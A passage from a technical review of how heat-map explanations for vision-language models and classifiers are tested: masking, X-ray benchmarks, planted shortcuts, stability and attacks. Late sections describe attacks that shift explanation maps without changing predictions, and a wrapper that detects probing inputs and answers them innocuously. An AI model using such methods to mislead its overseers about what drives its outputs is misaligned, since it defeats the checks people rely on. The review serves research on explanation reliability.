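On 200 image–question pairs, the metric had a rank correlation of 0.92 with this simplified index and took 11 seconds per pair instead of 281. This supports using the metric as a faster substitute for the eight-group calculation, but it does not show that either one measures faithfulness. Both use the same blurred patches and masked words, and both treat the top patches as one block and the top words as another, so a flaw in the masking or grouping would affect both alike.

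The two calculations also share some of their arithmetic, so some of their agreement is built in. The index averages the interaction over the 64 possible selections of the six background groups. Synergistic Faithfulness uses only two of those selections, one with all the background visible and one with all of it masked, and the index's formula gives these two 2/7 of the total weight. The correlation was also 0.90 for random order alone, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between questions. A metric could track those differences closely and still rank the attribution methods incorrectly.

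### Whether masked inputs are too unnatural

Models rarely see half-masked photographs in training, so a model's reaction to one may reflect the mask more than the content it hides. Kowsar and colleagues raise this objection to deletion and insertion tests, and their own data illustrate it well. They tested 11 attribution methods with six metrics on two image classifiers and on CLIP with its text encoder removed, using everyday photographs from ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. There was no question to mask, so language priors could not interfere.

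In the study's supplement, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165, where lower is better) on ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 classifier. Kowsar and colleagues included a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions, as a stand-in for a poor explanation. It had the worst insertion score (0.149), but its deletion score of 0.082 was about half of Grad-CAM's. The random version also beat Grad-CAM on deletion with CLIP (0.106 versus 0.248).

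The most likely reason is the shape of the masks. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so masking based on them removes large blocks and leaves the rest of the image intact. Noisy maps scatter the masked pixels, which damages textures and edges across the whole image, so even a poor map can get a good deletion score.

The study's overall rankings need more caution than its individual scores. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, ranked first on ResNet-50 but second to last on the other classifier, ViT-Base. Occlusion, which slides a small mask across the picture, ranked first on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every model, which seems right, and offer a guide to choosing one. However, two of their six metrics, one meant to measure confidence and the other accuracy, have identical values in every row of the ImageNet results, so the average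 rank counts the same numbers twice. The main paper also ranks SmoothGrad first for CLIP on ImageNet, with an average rank of 2.83, but the supplement lists its average rank as 5.50 and ranks a different method first.

Researchers who mask parts of an image given to an MLLM have to decide what a masked patch should look like. Ky and colleagues blurred patches heavily instead of blacking them out, because a black patch can make a model behave erratically. The blur removes detail but keeps the overall colours. This may be adequate when the question is whether a racket is present, but when the question is what colour a bus is, the blurred patch still shows the answer. They replaced masked words with a meaningless filler token, so the model receives a question that no user would ask.

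Lotfinia and colleagues found that an uninformative image can push a model towards one answer. They replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three MLLMs that normally used the image (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B) then answered no to every question about a finding, except those they declined to answer. Gemma-4-26B often declined, usually on the grounds that the picture showed no chest. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers when it received no image, but at most 41.3% when it received the noise or the cat.

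Answering "No" is reasonable, since noise contains no pneumonia. But a masked image can then count as evidence of absence, which undermines the interaction term. In the synergy example above, the probability of the correct answer was 0.50 with the words alone. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes", and a masked image makes the model almost certain of "No", so that the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.05. The interaction rises from +0.40 to +0.85. If the correct answer is "No", its probability with the words alone is 0.95, and the interaction drops to −0.05. The same response to masking would make the model appear strongly synergistic on one question and slightly redundant on the other.

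Swapping in another real image is a more natural alternative. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from a different patient, with either the same or the opposite label for the finding. In the three MLLMs that used the image, the opposite-label swap changed 48 to 54% of the answers that had been correct, and the same-label swap changed 22 to 26%. In Mistral-Small-4-119B the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it didn't, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The swaps give much better evidence of image use than noise does, although they cannot show which part of the image mattered.

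To test individual regions, Lotfinia and colleagues returned to masking and added a control. In the 452 X-rays where a radiologist had marked the finding, they blacked out the marked area and, in a separate test, an area of the same size elsewhere. Blacking out the finding changed 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, while the control changed 3.0% when it was in a corner and 9.6% when it was at a matching position in the chest, usually the mirror image of the finding. Most of the effect in Gemma-4-26B therefore came from hiding that particular area. For Qwen3-VL-32B, masking the finding changed 17.5% of answers, compared with 9.8% for the corner and 13.5% for the matching position. Some of the effect at the matching position may come from hiding real signs of disease, because diseases such as pulmonary oedema often affect both lungs. That explanation doesn't apply to the corner, where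 a black rectangle still changed more than half as many of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers as one over the finding.

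## Tests where the decisive image region is known

The radiologists' boxes in Lotfinia and colleagues' study show where a finding is, but the model may have relied on other parts of the image. Before scoring maps against a reference region, researchers need evidence that the model relied on that region. They can edit the region and keep only the cases in which the answer changes, or train a model to rely on a cue they planted.

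### Building a reference answer for chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, took the editing route. They started with 6,170 questions from three public datasets (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR) that come with boxes showing where each finding is. Every question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and concerns a finding that the annotations record, so the correct answer is always yes. They put the questions to six open MLLMs from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and MedGemma families, and applied three filters to each model's answers:

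1. The model must answer correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image generator that can redraw part of an X-ray, removes the finding from the boxes. The model's answer must change to no.
3. RadEdit redraws everything outside the boxes, once without the finding and once without any abnormality. The model must still answer yes both times.

The third filter guards against a model that answers "no" whenever an X-ray looks artificial. Such a model would probably also answer "no" when RadEdit had redrawn the background, which is usually the larger part of the image.

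Xiong and colleagues ran the filters once with direct yes-or-no answers and once with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The cases that passed form MedGround-Bench, which has 3,940 samples, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. Each sample pairs one model with one question, so the same X-ray can appear several times.

About 95% of the pairings failed a filter. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2.3% of the questions passed in direct mode. For Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on it that Xiong and colleagues tested separately, 4.9% passed. Most of the excluded questions were ones the model answered wrongly, but even among those it answered correctly, only about 9% passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 15% for Lingshu-7B.

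Xiong and colleagues call the other correct answers "ungrounded", which is too strong. A model that answers yes regardless of the image would fail the second filter, but so would a model that detected the finding if RadEdit failed to remove all of it. The first explanation is likely for Gemma3-4B, which answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly but passed all three filters on only 3%.

### Overlap, precision and recall

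To compare a map with the reference boxes, Xiong and colleagues turned the map into boxes too. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of its non-zero pixels and drew a box around each connected group, up to ten boxes per picture. If A is the area the method marks and B is the reference area, then:

precision = (A ∩ B) / A

recall = (A ∩ B) / B

IoU = (A ∩ B) / (A ∪ B)

Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the method marked. IoU (intersection over union) falls when a method marks too much or too little. Suppose the reference covers 20% of a picture, and a method marks half of that area plus 5% of the picture outside it. Precision is then 10/15 (67%), recall is 10/20 (50%) and IoU is 10/25 (40%).

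The table gives the direct-mode results, in per cent, for the 11 existing methods and for MedFocus, a method that Xiong and colleagues developed.

| Method | ImaGenome IoU | Precision | Recall | VinDr-CXR IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 23.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7 | 22.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
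| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 100.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 68.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 44.4 | 65.4 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 60.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
| Asking the model for coordinates | 8.2 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| Asking the model, then outlining with MedSAM | 37.6 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 86.1 |
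| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 43.8 |
| RISE (random masks) | 19.2 | 50.4 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 79.9 |

Gradient-weighted attention appears to be the best of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but it scores the same as marking the entire picture would. Marking everything gives 100% recall, and precision and IoU both equal the share of the picture that the reference boxes cover. The method's scores follow this pattern on all three datasets, so the reference boxes must cover about 39% of the average picture in ImaGenome, 8% in VinDr-CXR and 23% in PadChest-GR.

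The underlying map need not be uniform, because a thin connected band that touches all four edges also produces a box covering the whole picture. Xiong and colleagues chose the layer for this method by its IoU on 144 held-out questions, which may have favoured layers that produce such boxes.

None of the 11 existing methods beats marking the whole image in IoU on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. This supports the conclusion that they locate the evidence poorly, but IoU is a harsh measure here because it rewards large boxes when the reference is large. A fairer test compares precision with the share of the image that the reference covers, which is about the precision that randomly chosen pixels would achieve. Occlusion reached 60% precision on ImaGenome, where chance is 39%, and 22% on VinDr-CXR, where chance is 8%, so its maps do contain information about where the evidence is.

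Attention rollout did much worse than chance on both datasets, but it ranked second of eight methods on Ky and colleagues' Synergistic Faithfulness metric. Because the two studies used different models and images, their results don't show which ranking is wrong, but neither ranking can be safely applied to other models or images.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits medical vision-language models with three tests, the first of which is a comparison with chance. A map must overlap the expert's box more than it overlaps shifted and randomly placed boxes, it must agree with radiologists' outlines, and hiding its highest-scoring patches must affect the model's output. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one test. Ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, which makes it less likely that the tests are too strict.

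### What better thresholds and written reasoning change

Keeping only the top 10% of pixels disadvantages a method when the reference covers 39% of the image. Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the cut-off for three methods, separately for each MLLM, on the 144 held-out questions. Averaged over all the direct samples, IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the single attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion, compared with 37.9% for MedFocus.

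The gains from tuning came from marking more of the image. Occlusion's recall rose from 41% to 67%, while its precision fell from 45% to 38%. Marking the whole image would give both an IoU and a precision of about 26% on the same samples, so tuning brought the IoU of all three methods to roughly the level of an uninformative map. Their precision was still above 26%, which again shows that the maps contain some information that IoU doesn't capture.

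In reasoning mode, the methods had to explain the whole written output, and many scored lower than in direct mode. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5% to 23.7% IoU, while MedFocus fell only from 54.3% to 53.0%. MedFocus fell more on two other datasets. When its per-model results are averaged, weighted by the number of samples, it drops from about 15% to 10% on VinDr-CXR and from about 33% to 27% on PadChest-GR. The filters kept different questions in the two modes, so some of these changes may come from the samples rather than the reasoning.

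### How MedFocus works

MedFocus scores 11 whole anatomical regions, including each lung and the outline of the heart, instead of pixels. To find these regions in a new X-ray, the software starts from a normal X-ray with known regions. It then uses a technique called optimal transport to calculate how to move the normal X-ray's brightness onto the new one with the least total movement. Disease can add or remove bright areas, so the calculation lets some brightness appear or disappear. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then refines each region.

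The software next blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four left–right pairs such as both lungs. It keeps the model's original output fixed and measures how much less likely each token becomes. The score for region c is:

Δ(c) = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original image) − log p(yₜ | image without c))

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the output, and each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. If blacking out the heart lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 0.90 to 0.45, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. MedFocus uses the region or pair with the highest Δ as the explanation. If no region or pair lowers the probability of the output by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole picture to indicate that it found no decisive region.

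MedFocus returned this "no region" result much less often in reasoning mode. Xiong and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes models rely more consistently on anatomy. A simpler possible explanation is that the formula adds up every drop in probability and ignores every rise. In a 200-token output, a 1% drop per token gives a Δ of about 2, which means the probability of the whole output has fallen by 87%. Long outputs will therefore pass the threshold even if blacking out a region only slightly disturbs each word.

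### How much of MedFocus's lead is real

MedFocus scores 54% on ImaGenome, well above the 39% for marking everything, and has the highest precision in the table. But ImaGenome suits the method unusually well, because the reference boxes outline anatomical regions and MedFocus takes its list of 11 regions from the same dataset. It picks from shapes that closely resemble the correct answers, while occlusion has to assemble them from small patches. MedFocus's choice included the left lung in 75% of the ImaGenome samples and the right lung in 74%, so a baseline that always returned both lungs would show how much of the lead comes from this advantage.

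The two MedGemma models also account for 63% of the ImaGenome samples in direct mode, and the published average weights every sample equally. Weighting the six models equally instead gives MedFocus an average of 49.9%.

MedFocus's lead over plain occlusion nearly disappears on VinDr-CXR, where the reference boxes are much smaller, with an IoU of 14.9% against 13.6%. Occlusion had higher precision, at 22.1% against 16.0%, but MedFocus had much higher recall. MedFocus tends to highlight a lung when the evidence is a nodule, as in one of Xiong and colleagues' examples. Occlusion might better serve a radiologist who wants to know which spot the model relied on, even though it misses more than half of the reference area on average.

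MedFocus looks for regions whose removal changes the output, and the benchmark keeps only cases where removing a region changes the answer. Methods that intervene on the image might have an advantage for that reason alone. The evidence for this is mixed. Occlusion and RISE also intervene on the image, and neither came close to MedFocus on ImaGenome, although RISE averaged over only 64 random masks per picture. When Xiong and colleagues replaced MedFocus's black boxes with edits by RadEdit, the tool that built the benchmark, its overall IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%, so sharing the benchmark's editor does not explain MedFocus's lead. But the benchmark's filters still favour any method that searches for one compact region with a large effect.

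Xiong and colleagues also checked whether a black box disrupts the model wherever it is placed. The original answer's probability averaged 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus chose, and 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere. Some gap is inevitable because MedFocus chooses the region that lowers this probability most when blacked out, but a gap this wide probably also reflects what the region contains.

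### What the surviving samples leave open

A region can be necessary for an answer without being the only evidence the model uses. Suppose a model diagnoses an enlarged heart by comparing the heart's width with the chest's. Redrawing the heart would change the answer, but redrawing the background might change neither the chest's width nor the answer. A map that marked both the heart and the edges of the chest would be faithful but would lose precision on MedGround-Bench. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use other evidence and that the filters may remove cases that depend on such proportions.

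The samples are also easier than the average question, since the model answered correctly and one local edit was enough to change its answer. That makes the poor results of existing methods stronger evidence against them, but a good result might not carry over to the 95% of pairings that the filters removed. The benchmark contains no questions that the model answered wrongly, which is when a doctor most needs to know what misled it.

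### Shortcuts planted in training

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to use a cue they have chosen. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the text output of Gemma-3-4B, an open MLLM, with a small classifier. They trained the classifier to label chest X-rays normal or abnormal, and stamped a hospital marker, "RVS", on 6% of the studies to signal the abnormal label. In a second task, with handwritten digits, a small corner marker signalled the digit 0. They then tested the explanation methods on images where the classifier followed the marker even though the rest of the evidence contradicted it.

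The X-ray marker's IoU with the explanation was 0.15 for MultiViz, 0.14 for KernelSHAP, 0.07 for EAGLE and 0.00 for input × gradient. Because the marker is so small, a map that covers it completely but highlights ten times its area scores only 0.10. A score of 0.00 means that the map missed the marker almost entirely. Hasić and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), scored highest, at 0.84. It uses image and text generators to search for edits that change the prediction. As with MedFocus, the test suits the method, because removing one compact mark is the kind of edit CMA searches for. The test sets were also small, with 10 X-rays and 15 digit images per group before Hasić and colleagues dropped the cases in which the classifier ignored the marker.

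A method can detect a shortcut without locating it. Hasić and colleagues also used each method's split of credit between image and text to flag predictions that relied unusually heavily on one of them. EAGLE scored 0.995 at separating X-rays with the shortcut from those without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), despite its IoU of 0.07. This worked because the marker was rare and shifted the classifier from relying mainly on text to relying mainly on the image. If a shortcut were present in most of the training data, the reliance it caused would look normal.

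Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (*GridVQA-X*, 2026) trained two models with the same architecture, one with a shortcut and one without. Both answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" In the shortcut model's training pictures, every red square was left of the circle, so the model could ignore "left of" and count all the red squares. It scored 100% on pictures of that kind and 49% on pictures with red squares on both sides. A faithful tool should explain the two models differently, but MultiViz placed about 44% of its map's weight on the reference objects, such as the blue circle, for both. The models were versions of MDETR, an older system for locating objects named in a text, so the result may not hold for MLLMs.

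Belsare and colleagues also count any weight on a red square to the right of the circle as unfaithful, because changing its colour or shape would not change the correct answer. This criterion doesn't take into account how the model finds the answer. A model that counts correctly still has to look at that square to rule it out, and a map that highlights it may accurately reflect that step. The same problem affects an earlier test, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), which scores heat maps against the relevant objects in computer-generated scenes.

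### Everyday photographs

The nearest equivalent on natural photographs involves an image classifier, not an MLLM. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes adding a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses, after which the classifier recognised 100% of sunglasses pictures that contained the circle. The study's attribution method is itself a network, and it had been trained using the original classifier. Its first map for the altered classifier highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses, and the map moved towards the circle only after the method had updated itself on the altered classifier. A trained attribution method can therefore produce outdated maps when the model it explains has changed.

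For MLLMs, researchers have instead used the boxes around objects in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), which introduced EAGLE, reports that the highest point of EAGLE's map falls on the object named in a caption more often than any rival's does. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) uses a reference answer that depends even less on the model under test, since GPT-4o writes a question for each photograph and names the object needed to answer it. Both tests compare a tool's output with what a sensible viewer would look at, so success is weak evidence that the tool would expose a shortcut. EAGLE's map, for example, had low overlap with the planted X-ray marker, though that test used a different model and a stricter measure.

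A photograph test is easier to construct when the correct map is empty. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. The tool in that study builds its maps from transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's layers with more readable parts. Removing the patches it ranked highest barely changed the probability of the answer, but removing any other patches would probably have had just as little effect. The harder version of this test requires the tool's scores to be close to zero before anyone removes a patch.

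## Tests that disturb the image while the answer stays the same

Cameras, phones and websites compress, resize and crop photographs before a model receives them. Stability tests disturb images in similar ways to check whether a heat map stays about the same. The disturbances must not change the model's answer, which is difficult with MLLMs because even tiny disturbances sometimes change it.

### How often ordinary disturbances change the answer

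In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each test picture. They shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped the edges, shrank them slightly, rotated them by 30 degrees, or wrote text over them. When asked whether one picture showed two monarch butterflies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes, but it answered no after the picture was shifted by two pixels.

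On everyday photographs, the alterations changed 4 to 9% of the answers given by five open MLLMs. With 27 chances per picture, the answer changed at least once on 23 to 52% of pictures. For GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, the figure was 93%, but that came mostly from overlaid text such as 'Answer "No"', which is not a harmless change. Sideways shifts alone changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 19% of pictures.

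Rewording the question has similar effects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every rephrasing of a question only 67% of the time. Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* that wordier questions, such as "Please look carefully and answer: is there a cat?", spread a model's attention over a wider range of visual detail and make the model more robust to corrupted images. An attention-based map could therefore change when the user adds a polite phrase. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) reports that, in the related task of finding the region a phrase describes, "a person" and "a human" led to different regions in 17% of 263 images.

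Stronger corruptions do more damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists blur, upsampling and elastic distortion among the most harmful for several Gemma, InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. A stability test that used them would have to discard more cases because the model's answer would change more often.

### Why a fair test keeps only unchanged answers

A heat map explains one particular answer, so if noise makes a classifier say "wolf" instead of "dog", the map should change. Counting that change against the tool would treat the model's sensitivity to noise as a flaw in the explanation.

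Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built their benchmark around this point. They disturbed each picture in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. They compared maps only when the classifier's top class stayed the same, and scored each pair of maps on three components:

- Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark in the two maps.
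- Rank agreement measures whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The benchmark rescales the usual correlation so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 means no relationship and 0 means the reverse order.
- Top-100 overlap is the IoU of the 100 highest values in each map, out of 150,528.

The final score is the average of the three. The results for ImageNet photographs are below. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random starting points, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on partly masked copies of the picture.

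| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

An overlap of 0.060 means that the two integrated-gradients maps shared only about 11 of their top 100 values. The rank scores also make the maps look more similar than they are. The published averages match the rank column only if that column uses the rescaled correlation, so 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21.

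Grad-CAM ranked first on all three datasets, but this may reflect its low resolution more than its reliability. In most of these classifiers, it produces a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, which software then enlarges and smooths. The resulting map doesn't show small changes within a cell.

The benchmark found that rotation disturbs maps more than noise does, but this result is harder to interpret. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the maps position by position and don't describe any step that rotates the second map back. If rotation moves a dog within the frame and the highlight moves with it, the overlap falls even though the explanation hasn't changed.

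### How many cases survive the filter

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report retention rates, the share of image pairs in which the top class stayed the same after the disturbance. Averaged over models and datasets, the rate was 34.5% for noise, 30.9% for rotation, 1.0% for compression, 0.8% for brightness and 0.1% for the 20-pixel shift. Without the filter that removes pairs whose top class changed, most comparisons would have been between explanations of different answers.

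These rates are suspiciously low and conflict with other figures in the paper. The paper gives the average for ImageNet as 63.3%, but taking the highest rate listed for each of the five disturbances, on any model and dataset, gives an average of only 41%. It also reports that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but a rate that rounds to 0.0% would leave fewer than 20 pairs in even the largest dataset.

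One problem is that two of the datasets did not suit the classifiers. For MS-COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each classifier's output layer and apparently did not train the new one, which would make the predictions close to arbitrary. The benchmark still provides good evidence for filtering, but its exact stability scores need replication.

Filtering favours easy cases even when the rates are right. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the questions whose answers stayed the same under every visual alteration, compared with 79% overall. Users can learn little from a stability score based on such questions about the uncertain answers for which an explanation would be most useful.

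### The missing test for MLLMs

All four models in the benchmark are image classifiers, and no published study appears to have run the same test on an MLLM's heat maps. Related work covers only part of the test. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses saliency maps to train an MLLM and adds noise to its test images, but it then measures accuracy, not whether the maps change. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measures the stability of explanations in text-only models. The sets of important words before and after a trivial addition to the prompt had an overlap of 0.44 to 0.62, but the test used ten prompts per model and apparently did not require the answer to stay the same.

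The nearest evidence for an MLLM comes from research on reducing the computation models need. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) studied which of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens could be deleted. They changed the colour of the padding around a picture, added mild noise or altered the resolution, and recorded how much attention each patch received. The attention shifted considerably, but whether the answer was correct did not change on 94.4 to 95.7% of questions. The answer itself may have changed more often, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

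Song and colleagues measured the instability of a patch's attention across versions of a picture by dividing its standard deviation by its average. Suppose four versions give one patch attention scores of 0.008, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.012, and another patch 0.001, 0.002, 0.007 and 0.030. Both average 0.010, but the instability is 0.14 for the first patch and 1.18 for the second. When Song and colleagues deleted tokens with similar average attention, deleting the unstable ones reduced accuracy less than deleting the stable ones, so stability helps indicate which patches matter for accuracy. The practical gain was small, though. With 64 tokens left, taking stability into account raised accuracy on one benchmark from 58.6% to 59.0%.

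A full test on an MLLM would need a stricter filter than the one for classifiers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 corruptions and warn that a model may keep its answer while the probability of that answer falls. If "red" falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and remains the top answer, a filter that checks only whether the answer changed would keep the case, although the map now explains a much weaker preference.

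Researchers would also need to know how often the answer changes when the image and prompt stay the same. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), two such runs of a medical vision-language model gave the same verdict on 57 of 60 items. Agreement was almost as high with a blank image, at 55 of 60, so a steady answer is not evidence that the model used the image.

Internal representations may be less stable than answers. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that corruption damaged the information in the connector's output more than the information in the image encoder or the written response, especially in LLaVA-1.5. A tool that reads visual tokens directly could therefore produce a different explanation even when the answer stays the same.

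### Deliberate attacks on heat maps

Someone who wants to mislead a user can search for the disturbance that changes an attribution map the most. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) traces such attacks on image classifiers back to 2019, when Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. used alterations too faint to see to change the maps without changing the prediction. In the same year, Heo et al. altered the model instead, training it so that Grad-CAM and other methods produced misleading maps. Slack et al. (2020) attacked LIME and SHAP, which probe a model with artificial inputs. They wrapped the model in software that recognised those inputs and gave innocuous answers to them, but left the model's answers to real inputs unchanged.

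Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift attack, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this work to CLIP. It targets heat maps that show how closely the vector for each image patch matches a text. The attacker changes a photograph's pixels to push the highlight towards a chosen part of the picture, while trying to keep CLIP's predicted label the same. In one example, the label stays "bench" while the highlight moves from the bench to the background.

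The table gives the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, for three CLIP encoders and three sets of photographs. A lower number means a larger change.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Class probabilities changed by at most 0.004. The overlap scores don't support Babadi and Karimipour's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily". At a score of 0.45, the two maps still share about 62% of their top patches, and at 0.87 they share 93%. A low score also shows only that the map changed, not that the highlight moved where the attacker wanted.

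An attacker may not have access to the exact encoder that a system uses. Babadi and Karimipour therefore made altered images with one encoder and tested them on the others:

| Encoder used for the attack | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Images made with ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on the other two encoders as on ViT-B/32 itself. Those made with ViT-L/14 transferred poorly.

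### How well the evidence supports X-Shift

The main gap is that there is no control with random noise of the same strength. Ordinary noise also moves maps, so an overlap of 0.86 may not be due to the attack. A comparison of X-Shift versions adds to this concern. The full attack gave an overlap of 0.79, while a version that only tried to preserve the prediction, without targeting the map, changed the map more, with an overlap of 0.72. The paper's text reports the opposite, so two rows of the table may be swapped. If so, the untargeted version scored 0.82, and targeting the map added very little to the change.

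The probability figure is weak evidence that the prediction stayed the same. Babadi and Karimipour also ran standard attacks designed to change the predicted label, and these succeeded in all eight reported cases, even though the largest change in any class probability ranged from only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The software probably spread the probability almost evenly over many classes, so a tiny change could alter which class ranked first. A direct count of unchanged labels would be more convincing, but the paper gives one only for two examples, an airplane and a cat.

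The attack also changed CLIP's summary vector most where it worked best. On ImageNet, the similarity between the summary vectors before and after the attack was about 0.81 for the two encoders with the lowest overlaps, and 0.95 for the third. The claim that the attack changed the map but not the model's overall representation of the image is therefore weakest for the encoders whose maps changed most.

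X-Shift uses gradients, which in practice an attacker gets by running the model's weights, although the method is described as needing no access to the model's parameters. This is easy for CLIP, whose weights are public, but an attacker targeting a commercial model would have to rely on alterations made with a public model transferring to it. The evidence that people cannot see the alterations consists of sample images and, in one comparison, a limit of 4 steps out of 255 on each colour value. Changes that small are probably hard to notice, but Babadi and Karimipour did not test this with viewers.

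None of these tests used an MLLM. The maps compare image patches with a text in a way that LLaVA-1.5 does not. *JECA^2* (2026) attacks vision-language models that detect doctored photographs and moves their Grad-CAM maps away from the doctored area, but it also aims to reverse the models' verdict, so it is not a test in which the answer stays the same.

### When the map moves and the output doesn't

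Even if X-Shift works as described, it may not corrupt a good explanation. CLIP computes its score from the summary vector alone, so the patch–text comparisons in the heat map don't affect it. Suppose "bench" matches the bench patch at 0.30 and a ground patch at 0.20, and an attacker swaps the two numbers without changing the summary vector. The score stays the same. I would count the heat map as unfaithful even before the attack, which only made the problem visible.

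Babadi and Karimipour call these similarity maps faithful but do not test this in their paper. The maps may be unfaithful even without an attacker. CLIP's raw patch–text similarity scores are often higher for background patches than for the object in question, so Song and colleagues reversed the sign of the scores in their own method.

The argument does not apply to every kind of map. Gradients can differ sharply between two nearly identical images even when the output hardly changes. A gradient map may then correctly describe the model's local response to each image and still poorly explain why the model gave its answer.

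The model may also have changed which evidence it used, as in the earlier banana example. Song and colleagues selected 64 visual tokens in two ways, first by attention and then by how much the tokens differed from each other and suited the question. On four benchmarks the two selections overlapped by only 0.18 to 0.26, yet accuracy differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. If several sets of patches are each enough for an answer, a disturbance could make the model switch from one set to another.

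Masking can help separate these cases. A researcher would mask the patches that each map ranks highest, in both the original and the disturbed image. If the patches from the new map matter more in the disturbed image than in the original, the model probably changed its evidence and the map reflected the change. If masking either set has no more effect than masking random patches, the map was probably unfaithful all along, unless redundant evidence elsewhere preserved the answer. Babadi and Karimipour did not run this test.

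### Defences for heat maps

One defence is to train the model so that its attribution maps stay consistent. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains image classifiers with a penalty on maps that change when the picture is transformed, for example by flipping it. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 for ViT-L/16, while accuracy fell slightly. The maps also located objects better, most clearly with the attribution method used in training. The improvement only partly carried over to a gradient-based method, so some of the gain may come from fitting the model to one tool.

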